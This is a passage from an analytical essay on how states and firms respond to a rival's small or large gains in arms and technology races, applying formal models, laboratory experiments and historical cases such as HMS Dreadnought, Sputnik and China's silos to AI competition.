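If k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, then ab (1) is greater than kl (0.25), so the race is stable and both countries settle at 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 units.

If Y becomes more ambitious and h rises by D, Y's arms eventually rise by 1.33D and X's by 0.67D. If D is 0.3, X adds 0.2 units, and if D is 30, it adds 20. In both cases X adds half as much as Y and takes the same time to get halfway to its new level. X's response to a one-off gain is also proportional. If Y suddenly acquires 10 extra units but h stays the same, X climbs to about 1.9 units above its old level before both countries drift back to 20. If Y acquires one extra unit, X climbs by 0.19.

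In the linear model, X reacts in proportion to the gain, so the model can't produce what either hypothesis predicts. X reacts to even the smallest gains and follows the same rule for the largest.

A country that reacts in proportion to a rival's gains can appear to react only to large ones. *Econometrics and Arms Races* (Rattinger, 1976) describes a model in which a country moves only part of the way toward its desired arms level each year, because defense programs take time. Suppose country X wants to match half of any gain by its rival but gets only a fifth of the way there in the first year. That year, it adds 0.1 units in response to a gain of 1 unit, and 1 unit in response to a gain of 10. If published budgets are too vague to show changes below half a unit, outsiders will see only the reaction to the large gain.

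Rattinger also points out that countries in Richardson's model respond to cuts exactly as they do to increases. If Y cuts its arms by one unit, X cuts its own by as much as it would have raised them had Y added a unit. Many Western leaders in the 1970s believed that the Soviet Union had kept building while the West slackened, a pattern the classical equations can't explain. Rattinger proposes an asymmetric reaction instead. In its most extreme form, a country responds to every new high in its rival's arms and ignores every reduction.

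### A threshold, and the baseline behind it

A reaction threshold is the smallest change that yields the two hypotheses. Suppose X does nothing until Y's arms are at least 3 units above a baseline, and then responds to the whole gap. X has good reasons to do this, because reopening a budget is difficult and many apparent small gains are measurement error.

X reacts if Y gains 10 units at once, but if Y makes ten separate gains of 1 unit, whether X reacts depends on how it sets its baseline.

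| X's baseline | One gain of 10 | Ten gains of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to Y's latest level after every gain | X reacts | X never reacts |
| Fixed until X reacts, then reset | X reacts | X reacts after the third, sixth and ninth gains |
| Moved a fifth of the way to Y's latest level after every gain | X reacts | X first reacts after the fifth gain |

Y ends up 10 units stronger in every case. If X resets its baseline after each gain, it sees ten gains of 1, each well below the threshold of 3, and never responds. If X keeps its baseline fixed, the gains accumulate until they reach the threshold, and X responds to 9 of the 10 units.

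The third row follows a rule that Rattinger calls adaptive expectations, under which a country's new estimate of its rival is a weighted average of its old estimate and what the rival did. If the old estimate has weight w and Y gains 1 unit each period, the gap that X perceives rises toward 1 ÷ (1 − w) but never exceeds it. The gap passes 3 only if w is more than two-thirds. A state that gives equal weight to its old estimate and its rival's latest action never perceives a gap of more than 2 units, however long Y keeps gaining.

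The quickest learner is therefore the easiest to overtake, even though good analysts update on new evidence. The problem arises when X uses the same estimate of Y both to forecast Y's next step and to judge whether X is still safe. The forecast needs an up-to-date estimate, but to judge its safety, X has to compare Y with something that doesn't change just because Y does, such as the strength of X's own defenses.

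The example also separates two hypotheses that look the same at first, because X does nothing after one or two small gains whether its baseline is fixed or moving. If X resets the baseline after each gain, small gains never matter, as the small-gain hypothesis implies. But if something later forces X to compare Y with the old baseline, such as a crisis or a new government that orders a review, X discovers that the gains have added up.

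In AI, the usual baseline is a trend line. It moves even faster than a baseline that X resets after every gain, because it rises before the gain arrives, so an on-trend gain counts as zero. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival that stays exactly on trend for two years improves its time horizon about a hundredfold without ever exceeding expectations.

### Where a threshold could come from

The threshold of 3 units was arbitrary. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) shows how a threshold can arise from the states' own choices. Fearon objects that the countries in Richardson's model react automatically and never decide anything, even whether to use their weapons. In Fearon's model, two states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least r times as many arms as the defender.

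If arms are cheap enough and conquest is valuable enough, both states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If an attacker needs r times the defender's arms to win, each state stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1 ÷ (r − 1). When r is 3, each state stops at one unit. When r is 1.5, each stops at three, because four against three is a ratio of only 1.33. When r is 1.1, each stops at eleven, and if any advantage is enough to win, they never stop.

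In this model, whether a laggard reacts depends on how close its rival is to a winning ratio, so it may react to a small gap but not a larger one. Suppose the winning ratio, r, is 1.5. A state with 8 units facing a rival with 10 does nothing, because the rival could not win even with 11. A state with 4 units facing a rival with 5 almost certainly builds when arms are cheap, because the rival could win with 6.

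The stopping point also rises with the amount a state can build before its rival notices. By the same arithmetic, if each state could add four units unseen and r is 1.5, both would need nine units to be safe instead of three. A long deployment lag in AI could have a similar effect. Developers and governments would want a larger margin against rivals with hidden, unreleased models, even if the models they can see are all on trend.

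### Leading, trailing and drawing level

In the models discussed so far, a state that falls behind can always respond. In economists' models of patent races, a competitor that falls behind may give up. Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled two firms that must complete several stages of research to win a single prize. In their 1985 version, which involves no luck, a firm that falls far enough behind drops out because the leader could always finish first if it had to. The leader can then proceed at its own pace. In their 1987 version, progress depends partly on luck, so the follower still has some chance of winning and continues, but it makes less effort than the leader. Both firms work hardest when they are close together.

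Competition in this kind of race therefore eases after a large gain and intensifies after a small gain that brings the follower almost level with the leader. This is nearly the opposite of the rapid-gain hypothesis.

In 1999, the political scientist Vally Koubi modeled military technology races. In the model, states develop weapons in stages, and a state's research effort depends on whether it is ahead, behind or level. The main difference from a patent race is that a defeated firm loses its investment but can move to another market, while a state with inferior weapons still faces the same rival.

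Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading a commercial race is worth 10, being level is worth 2 and trailing is worth nothing. A trailing firm gains only 2 by catching up, while a level firm gains 8 by pulling ahead. Now suppose that leading a military race is worth 6, being level is worth 5 and trailing is worth −10, because the trailing state can be coerced. A trailing state gains 15 by catching up. A level state gains only 1 by pulling ahead, but it may still spend heavily to avoid falling behind.

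The laggard makes the effort to catch up if this value, multiplied by the increase in its chance of success, exceeds the cost of the effort. Suppose the effort costs 1 unit and raises that chance by 30 percentage points after a moderate jump by the leader, but by only 2 points after an enormous one. The state makes the effort after the moderate jump (15 × 0.30 = 4.5) and gives up after the enormous one (15 × 0.02 = 0.3). The firm gives up in both cases, because its expected gain is only 0.6 even after the moderate jump (2 × 0.30).

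Matching and discouragement are compatible, because a laggard may match a rival's gains up to some size and give up beyond it. That threshold is higher for a state that fears coercion than for a company that can sell something else. An AI developer's response therefore depends largely on whether it sees itself as competing for one prize or for a permanent place in a market that rewards several suppliers. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modeled AI firms in particular.

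### When a fast shift in power makes bargains fail

A laggard that can't catch up may still have a military advantage for the moment. James Fearon and Robert Powell showed in the 1990s that a fast enough shift in power can cause war even when both sides know all the facts and would be better off with a deal.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) reduce the argument to a model with two stages. In each stage, a rising side and a declining side divide one unit of value. The rising side makes an offer, and the declining side either accepts it or fights for the value of both stages. The declining side wins with probability P if it fights in the first stage and with a lower probability if it waits, and it loses C by fighting. Fighting at once is therefore worth 2P − C to the declining side on average.

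The most that the rising side can offer in the first stage is the whole unit. In the second stage, it has no reason to offer anything. The declining side is weaker by then, and a war would also put at risk what it received earlier, so it would accept nothing rather than fight. Peace is worth at most 1 to the declining side, which therefore attacks if

2P − C > 1

If the declining side's chance of winning a war now (P) is 0.8 and its cost of fighting (C) is 0.5, fighting is worth 1.1 to it and war follows. If P is 0.7, fighting is worth only 0.9, and the rising side can offer enough to avoid war. A binding promise from the rising side would prevent war even when P is 0.8, because the declining side needs only 1.1 of the 2 units available over both stages. But the rising side can't commit to keeping such a promise once it is strong.

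Abbink and colleagues tested this on students in Nanjing, who played for small sums. Between the first and second stages, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 to 30 percent in one version of the game and from 70 to 30 percent in the other. Theory predicts that every pair goes to war in the 80 percent version and that no pair does in the 70 percent version. Declining players attacked 56.6 percent of the time after the larger shift and 41.0 percent after the smaller one. When the rising player offered everything it could in the first stage, those rates were 46.8 and 25.1 percent.

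In the game with the larger shift, binding promises reduced the attack rate to 44.3 percent. Promises that the rising player could break made no difference, and declining players were right to disregard them, since rising players who reached the second stage offered, on average, less than one token out of ten. Free discussion and repeated play with the same partner both made attacks less frequent, and very large losses from fighting almost eliminated them when the first offer was as generous as possible. Larger shifts therefore make attacks more likely, as theory predicts, but the likelihood rises gradually instead of jumping at a sharp threshold.

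Fearon's original version continues indefinitely, which makes it possible to vary the speed of a shift while keeping its total size the same. The sides divide one unit in every period, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. The rising side would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ next period, and a war costs the declining side c. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

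Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10 units, and c is 2. The right side is then 0.02. If the rising side's chance of winning jumps from 30 to 70 percent in one period, the left side is 0.33 and war follows. The declining side can get 5 units on average by fighting now (70 percent of 10, minus the cost of 2). If it waits, its position next period is worth only 1 unit. It would need 4.1 units this period to make up the difference, but only 1 unit is available.

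If the same shift is spread over eight periods, at five percentage points each, the left side is 0.015 at the first step and lower after that. The rising side can keep the peace by giving up 0.95 of the first period's unit and less in each later period, and it still ends up just as strong.

These results resemble the threshold example, but here the small gains pass peacefully because the declining side notices each one and receives concessions in return. Someone looking only at military budgets would miss these concessions and record no reaction.

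In the formal model, the declining side can only accept or fight; it can't respond by building the same thing. But a state that could match its rival's AI model in six months could avoid a bad future bargain without going to war. The danger of an attack should therefore be greatest when a gain is large, the state that is behind can't match it, and that state is still strong in other ways. Nobody knows how much a given advance in AI would change a country's chances in a war, so the inequality shows what to estimate but can't yet be used to make forecasts.

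### Uncertainty about the shift

In these models, the shift in power is a given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) instead models a state's decision whether to invest in the capability that would make it stronger. If its rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, the state does better not to invest. A large shift that everyone can foresee may therefore never begin, and the states remain at peace.

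In the model, war becomes possible when the rival might not detect a state's investment in time. The state is then tempted to invest secretly and reveal the result only once it is complete. Knowing this, the rival may attack on suspicion, sometimes when the state has not invested at all. A preventive war can therefore be a mistake even if the decision to start it was sensible given the poor information available.

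A simplified calculation shows that a state may launch a preventive attack on weaker evidence when it fears a larger gain by a rival. Suppose the state would lose L if the rival completed a program and C if it attacked to prevent this, and it believes with probability q that the program exists. Attacking is worthwhile if qL is greater than C. If C is 1 and L is 0.5, the state holds back even when it is certain that the program exists. If L is 2, it attacks when it is more than 50 percent sure, and if L is 10, when it is more than 10 percent sure.

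*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state receives unreliable information about a rival's arms program. Bas and Coe found that the estimated time until completion predicts preventive war better than the program's existence does. A report that a rival is two years from a dangerous system may have no effect, but revising that estimate to two months could cause a crisis even though the rival's capability has not changed.

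Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage rely on Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, in which each side can see what the other is doing. The deployment lag makes it harder to assume that each side can.

### Knowing a rival's position and taking risks

Matching a rival may also mean using a technology before it is safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state's knowledge rises at random times, and its rival can see how much it has. In each period, a state can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The versions closest to the limit of its knowledge are the most capable and the most dangerous. A disaster is the worst outcome for both states, and the model measures the enmity between them by how bad it is to lose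 to the rival.

A close race is the most dangerous kind only in some circumstances. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard risks a disaster to try to win. Such a laggard can be more careful once it catches up. For example, in one set of values that Stafford and colleagues use, a state working at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, while a state one level further on can use an equally capable version of the technology with a 1 percent risk.

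A laggard gives up if a rival's jump leaves it with no chance of winning. If the jump leaves it behind but still in contention, it can become reckless, and the leader may then rush too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

Small technical changes can also alter behavior abruptly. In one chart from a formal model, where enmity is low, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they mostly wait or choose something safer. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make each use safer but the race more dangerous overall, because both states would then always use their most powerful version.

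Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what changes when states can't see each other's positions. Each state divides its effort between performance and safety. The winner of the race uses the technology, and the less it spent on safety, the more likely a disaster becomes. Their most important variable is decisiveness, written m, which is how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

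With a lead of 0.1, a state's chance of winning is 52 percent if m, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and over 99 percent if m is 50. Higher decisiveness usually makes states cut more corners, because a little extra performance raises their chance of winning so much.

When decisiveness is extreme and both states know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.125, and a disaster follows 87.5 percent of the time. If the gap is 0.4, the figure is 50 percent, and at 0.8 or more the leader can afford complete safety. (The percentages are artificial, but the direction is the point.)

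Information about a rival can therefore help or harm, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart and race harder when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is, on balance, more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. They also find that both sides invest less in safety if the eventual loser tests the technology during the race and can also cause a disaster through carelessness. This version of the model probably fits AI better, because developers release and use many models before anyone could be said to have won.

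The two models give different results for a large gap between bitter rivals. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the gap can be dangerous because a laggard might win by using the technology it already has, which gives it a reason to gamble. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of decisive races, the gap is safe because only the best performer can win, so a laggard can't win by gambling on inferior technology.

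Some evidence suggests that people do take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers in Brussels had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe option. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so a planned test would be more convincing.

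### Arms races in the laboratory

The economists who tested preventive war had earlier run an arms race experiment at a university in Melbourne. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned some money and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. The player with more rockets could pay $1.50 to strike the other, who then lost all earlier earnings and 90 percent of future ones. Both players took these losses if one struck when they had equal numbers of rockets, and only the attacker took them if the player with fewer rockets struck. Attackers earned nothing from a strike, so players who cared only about their own earnings, and expected the same of their opponents, would never buy a rocket or strike.

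| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Both start equal, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible, players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

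In the version with an equal start and visible rockets, both players in 12 of the 29 pairs bought one rocket every round, matching the smallest possible gain each time and staying exactly level. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and in nine of those the leader struck as soon as it was one rocket ahead.

A head start of half a rocket raised the strike rate from 45 to 70 percent. In this game, any lead makes a strike safe for the attacker, so a lead of half a rocket is as decisive as a lead of five. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart. Of the nine pairs that stayed peaceful, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets.

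The rules may explain this. A player can buy only one rocket per round, so a rival can erase a lead of half a rocket before the leader has time to respond, but not a lead of one and a half. A leader with the wider margin can therefore wait to see what the rival does. But the players chose their own margins, so the peaceful pairs may simply have contained more peaceful people.

In the laboratory, secrecy sharply reduced strikes but not spending. Uncertainty makes war possible in Debs and Monteiro's model, and the results may differ because the attackers face different risks. The state considering an attack in their model is still the stronger side and is unsure only about what its rival is building. A laboratory player who can't see the other's rockets doesn't know who is stronger, and a wrong guess is ruinous. Hidden AI capabilities could discourage an attack by a state that fears unknown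 retaliation, or provoke one by a state confident that it is ahead for now.

### Which assumptions lead to which response

Without further assumptions, the size of a gain predicts very little about the response. Any of the four main responses can follow a small or large gain, depending on what the gain lets the rival do, what the laggard can still achieve, and what each side can see.

| Response | When it follows a small gain | When it follows a large gain |
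|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | The gain is below the reaction threshold and the laggard resets its baseline each time | The rival still can't win by attacking, and the laggard loses little by being behind |
| Matching | The rival is one step from a decisive advantage, or small leads settle the contest | The gain exceeds the reaction threshold, trailing is costly and extra effort has a good chance of closing the gap |
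| Giving up | The laggard was already far behind, and only the winner gets anything | The chance of catching up becomes too small to justify the cost |
| Attacking | Any lead makes a strike safe, and the leader fears losing that lead before it can respond | Power shifts faster than the rising side can pay for, promises don't bind, and the declining side is still strong enough to gain by fighting now |

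## What past military rivalries show about reactions

In formal models, almost any response can follow a gain of any size, so only evidence about real rivals can show which responses are common. Most of the statistical evidence comes from political scientists who were studying whether arms races lead to war, rather than how states respond to rivals' gains.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace, whose strict definition of an arms race Scharre applies to AI, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each side's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two growth rates. Two states whose spending is growing 10 percent a year score 100, while a pair at 10 and 1 percent scores 10. By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (82 percent), compared with 3 of the other 71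 (4 percent).

The multiplication is flawed because a state arming at 50 percent a year against a rival arming at 2 percent also scores 100, though only one of them is racing. Paul Diehl made this objection in 1983. His more damaging objection was that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so two wars supplied most of his evidence. Diehl recoded the disputes and looked for build-ups on both sides. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25 percent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 percent). With so few cases, chance could easily produce that difference.

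Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by testing several measures of arms races against several lists of disputes. The link to war was positive and statistically significant whichever measure and list she used, and it held when she left out the contested pairs from the world wars. But it was far weaker than the link Wallace found. In one of her tests, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 other disputes (8 percent).

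Arming may still not cause the wars, since two states that expect to fight will probably arm first. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers had yet to show whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl took up this question in 2011 by studying arms races within long-running rivalries, and found that how well an arms race predicts war depends on the rivalry. More arms don't seem to make states much safer either. Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending improve deterrence only slightly.

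### Does one state's budget follow its rival's?

Researchers test the action-reaction idea by estimating how much a state's military spending changes, on average, when its rival's does. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) estimates this for 136 countries between 1988 and 2003, controlling for income, population, wars and democracy. In its main results, which compare each country with itself over time, rivals' spending had a small positive effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The combined spending of all the countries that affect a state's security, friendly or not, had a clear positive effect. This may be because neighbors copy one another's purchases, or because a danger in the region raises everyone's budget at once.

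Even well-known arms races are hard to find in budget data. According to Dunne and colleagues, India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have repeatedly found the pattern in Richardson's equations, but the pattern disappears in an analysis that measures the hostility between them instead. Many attempts to find it for Greece and Turkey have given no clear result, and results for the two superpowers depend on how the researcher sets up the equations. *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process* (Marra 1984) describes an emerging consensus that American spending did not react to Soviet spending at all. Marra found this puzzling because American defense planners said that it did.

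Two countries can also appear to be reacting to each other's military budgets when they are not. Suppose that they spend 100 and 80 units, and that each raises its budget by 5 percent a year because its own ministries and arms factories expect it. After ten years they spend 163 and 130. A regression of the larger budget on the smaller will fit perfectly and wrongly suggest that each extra unit spent by the smaller spender leads the larger one to spend 1.25 more.

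Rattinger (1975), in *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy*, addressed this problem for European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He estimated how much each budget would grow from bureaucratic momentum alone, then counted only departures from that path as possible reactions. This correction is sensible but can go too far, because if a state answers its rival's steady growth with steady growth, the method attributes the whole response to momentum. It therefore can't detect reactions to gains that follow the trend, which makes the small-gain hypothesis look better supported than it is.

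Overall military budgets hide other reactions, such as the competition in missile boats between Israel and Syria from 1967 to 1973. Whether spending counts as a build-up also depends on the baseline. Nioutsikos divides the history of a rivalry, such as that between Greece and Turkey, into periods, each with its own ordinary level of military spending, and looks for build-ups above that level. But he leaves it to historians to determine whether the two sides were arming because of each other.

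None of these studies separates small gains from large ones. Wallace's score rises with the speed of both build-ups, but it doesn't show whether one side made a jump and the other responded. *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974), a study for the National War College, comes closest. Jennings counted a race in quality only if weapons that made their predecessors obsolete arrived about every five years, and he deliberately left out incremental improvements. However, he was trying to date the races within a single rivalry, so he didn't compare responses to gains of different sizes. Only individual cases are available for that comparison.

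### HMS *Dreadnought* and the French ironclads

A typical battleship of 1905 displaced 13,000 tons and carried four 12-inch guns. HMS *Dreadnought*, commissioned the following year, displaced 18,000 tons and carried ten. Older battleships lost much of their value, and Britain owned more of them than any other country. Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) cites an estimate that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. Germany had 41 percent as many of the older battleships as Britain (26 to 63), but by 1908 it had authorized 75 percent as many of the new type (nine to twelve).

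Germany matched the *Dreadnought* mostly because it saw a chance to catch up with Britain, and much less because it was frightened. It laid down its first equivalent in 1907, less than two years after British workers had begun the *Dreadnought*, and in 1908 it raised its building rate to four large ships a year. The timing seems to fit the rapid-gain hypothesis, but the German program was older than the jump. Echevarria (2015) recounts in *Strategy and Arms Races* that a law of 1898 had paid for 19 battleships and a law of 1900 had set a target of 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the program, hoped that a strong enough fleet would intimidate Britain into sharing power overseas. Many Germans welcomed the *Dreadnought* because it let them start again in a class of ship where Britain had no great lead.

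The British made the jump knowing what would follow. Several navies had been considering a ship of this kind since 1903, and the United States authorized two in March 1905. Admiral John Fisher argued that since somebody was going to build one, Britain should be first. Huntington thinks Fisher was right, because Germany's fleet of new ships never exceeded 64 percent of Britain's.

Britain's largest reaction came in 1909, when the government suspected that Germany was secretly building warships faster than it had announced. It ordered four "contingency" dreadnoughts on top of the four in its regular program. Later evidence showed that the suspicion was groundless.

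A researcher looking only at budgets would have missed the *Dreadnought*. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain made its existing fleet obsolete with the new ship during those years and began to replace it. Britain had shifted its spending from old ships to new ones.

The race ended without an agreement. Germany built fewer heavy ships after 1912, and its army bills of 1912 and 1913 added 166,000 troops. By the end, according to Echevarria, Germany had 17 dreadnoughts in service and Britain had 29. Germany had matched Britain's jump in capability, but it gave up and spent the money elsewhere when Britain kept building more ships. This is nearly the opposite of what the two hypotheses predict, and it suggests that a long run of ordinary gains can discourage a laggard more than a single large one.

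Fifty years earlier, France had surprised the Royal Navy by laying down four ironclads (warships with iron armor) in 1858 and two more in 1859, when Britain had none. At first Britain did little. The Admiralty kept laying down wooden ships through 1860, and in 1861 it asked for more money for timber than ever before. But Britain launched an ironclad of its own in December 1860, thirteen months after the first French one. In February 1861 it learned that France had started ten more, and it responded with nine. By 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads and France had thirteen.

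For most of the nineteenth century, Britain's rule was never to introduce a ship that made its own fleet obsolete, but to be ready to outbuild any rival that did. The policy worked because Britain had more shipyards and more iron than its rivals. But it also left France with as many ironclads as Britain or more from 1860 to 1865, and Britain was lucky that no war came in those years.

### Sputnik

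The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on October 4, 1957. Five days later President Eisenhower told reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had some reason for calm. In 1955 the United States had announced its own satellite program and given top priority to its first long-range missile, Atlas. But the rocket that could lift Sputnik could also carry a warhead to an American city. The Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite in November, and in December the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad on live television.

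| Date | American response | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 1958 | Explorer 1, a satellite launched on an adapted Army missile | Copied the Soviet achievement within four months |
| February 1958 | The Advanced Research Projects Agency, for military research | Guarded against the next technical surprise |
| September 2, 1958 | The National Defense Education Act, worth about $1 billion | Paid for science and language teaching and student loans |
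| October 1, 1958 | NASA, with about $330 million for its first year | Put civilian space work under one agency |
| November 1960 | First patrol of a submarine armed with Polaris missiles | Countered Soviet missiles by making American ones hard to find |
| May 25, 1961 | President Kennedy's commitment to land a man on the moon, at an eventual cost of about $25 billion | Tried to outdo the Soviet Union in a contest it was winning |

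Explorer 1 is the clearest case of matching, and it was quick because the Army already had the rocket. Polaris was also under way before Sputnik, and the government sped it up. The education act served a domestic purpose as much as a military one. Supporters of federal aid to schools had failed for years to get it through Congress, and they succeeded by citing Sputnik. The most expensive response came three and a half years after Sputnik, when Kennedy was also reacting to a Soviet cosmonaut becoming the first person in space and to the failure of an American-backed invasion of Cuba.

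Eisenhower also rejected much of what was proposed to him. In November 1957 a committee recommended large increases in missile forces and a nationwide system of fallout shelters, and he refused to pay for the shelters. According to Jennings, American defense spending, excluding the cost of wars, stayed roughly level after 1953. By his criteria there was an intense arms race in 1949–53 and a moderate one in 1961–68, with none in between. In the polls he collected, the share of Americans who expected a war within five years was falling in the late 1950s, despite Sputnik, and jumped only in 1960, after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

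Sputnik therefore supports the rapid-gain hypothesis in a narrow sense. The United States quickly matched the satellite, but that was a small part of its response. Most of the money went to things that various Americans had already wanted or wanted for prestige.

### The Soviet missile build-up

The Soviet Union had fewer than 300 intercontinental missiles in 1965 and about 1,500 in 1972. The United States stopped adding missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054. The Soviets added a little under 200 a year on average, with no single leap, and passed the American total around the end of the 1960s.

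American officials kept expecting the Soviet missile build-up to stop. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a strategic force as large as the American one. Wohlstetter found that the Pentagon kept forecasting too few Soviet missiles, because officials tended to assume that the build-up would level off near the current number or at equality, and each year they moved that point. This is the moving baseline of the threshold model. Each year's surprise was modest compared with the last forecast, but the total change since 1965 was enormous.

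The United States didn't match the Soviet missiles. McNamara froze the main American force at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because he hoped the Soviets would also hold back. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1969 estimate that the Soviets were spending $16–18 billion a year on strategic forces, against $8–9 billion for the United States. The United States later reacted mostly by changing its plans for nuclear war. In January 1974, a new directive called for limited nuclear options, so that a president could respond to a small attack without launching thousands of warheads. In July 1980, another directed planners to target what Soviet leaders valued most and to prepare for a long nuclear war.

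The reaction in hardware was even weaker. The United States planned to build 200 new MX missiles because its existing silos were vulnerable, and it considered moving each missile among 23 shelters to hide it from the Soviets. It later cut the plan to 100 missiles and deployed 50, in the same kind of silo as before.

The late reaction fits the small-gain hypothesis, under which small gains add up. But the hypothesis also holds that perceived threat rises with each gain, and among the American public it fell. According to Jennings, 5 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the Soviet Union in 1954, 17 percent in 1967 and 34 percent in 1973. In 1960 more than half thought a peaceful settlement with the Russians impossible; in the early 1970s no more than 38 percent did. Relations improved during the years when the Soviet missile force grew fastest. Defense officials were more worried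 than the public, but even they spent most of the period expecting the build-up to end. The improvement in relations hid much of the effect that the new missiles might have had on perceived threat.

Counting missiles also understates what the United States did. It didn't copy the Soviet build-up, but from 1970 it fitted many of its missiles with several warheads each, and its total of strategic warheads more than doubled over the decade. Jennings notes that the Soviets were ahead in bombers and missiles combined from 1970 but still behind in warheads and in quality.

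### China's silos

For half a century after its first nuclear test in 1964, China kept a small arsenal while the superpowers built tens of thousands of weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads and expected it to at least double within a decade. In June 2021, independent researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the northwestern desert. Within weeks, researchers found two more fields, for a total of nearly 300 new silos in a country that had previously had about 20.

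China had been digging the silos for months before anyone outside noticed, and they were still empty. But American perceptions changed quickly. In August the head of US Strategic Command called the buildup a "strategic breakout". In November the Pentagon forecast that China would have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030, more than double what it had implied fourteen months before. The American estimate of China's future arsenal had jumped, though China's warhead count had not. A rival's gain can therefore count as a discontinuity for the people who must respond to it, even when the work behind it is gradual.

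The U.S. response has been slow and mixed. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration tried to cancel a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, but Congress continued the program and made it mandatory in December 2023. The administration also removed hedging against an uncertain future from the arsenal's stated purposes. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) called for restoring that purpose. In 2024, President Biden approved new guidance that gave China more weight in nuclear planning. In May 2025, President Trump announced Golden Dome, a national missile defense system, at an estimated cost of $175 billion. The New START treaty expired in February 2026, ending the legal limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for the United States and Russia. The United States can now put more warheads on the missiles it already has, which is its fastest way to enlarge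 its deployed force.

Other responses take a long time. Costlow and colleagues point out that the United States will have spent 25 years developing and building its new missile submarines by the time the last one enters service in the 2040s. They also note that it won't be able to make 80 warhead cores a year until the 2030s, though it made thousands a year during the Cold War. A state in this position could decide to match a rival's jump the week it hears of it and still field nothing new for a decade. An observer who judges the response by the next regular budget would find a decision but no new weapons.

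The United States also had little need to match China's buildup. Its stockpile of about 3,700 warheads was some six times China's. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Chinese warhead production had slowed and that China's total was still in the low 600s at the end of 2024. The United States was reacting to a gain by a state far behind it, and it mostly revised plans and invested in defense. Golden Dome is a response to Russian missiles and domestic politics as well as Chinese silos.

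### Quality, quantity and the dangerous early phase

Huntington argued that arms races in quantity, in which states build more of the same weapons, are much more likely to end in war than races in quality, in which states replace their weapons with better ones. AI competition looks more like a race in quality, because improvements in AI resemble the battleship *Dreadnought* more than a larger army.

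When states compete to build more of the same weapons, the one with more money and determination pulls ahead and stays ahead, and a rival about to fall hopelessly behind may prefer to fight while it still can. Huntington compares a race to develop new types of weapon to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line, so the state that is behind always has another chance. He also thought that the leader in each dash rarely gets far ahead, because scientists working on the same problem in different countries tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen device only ten months after.

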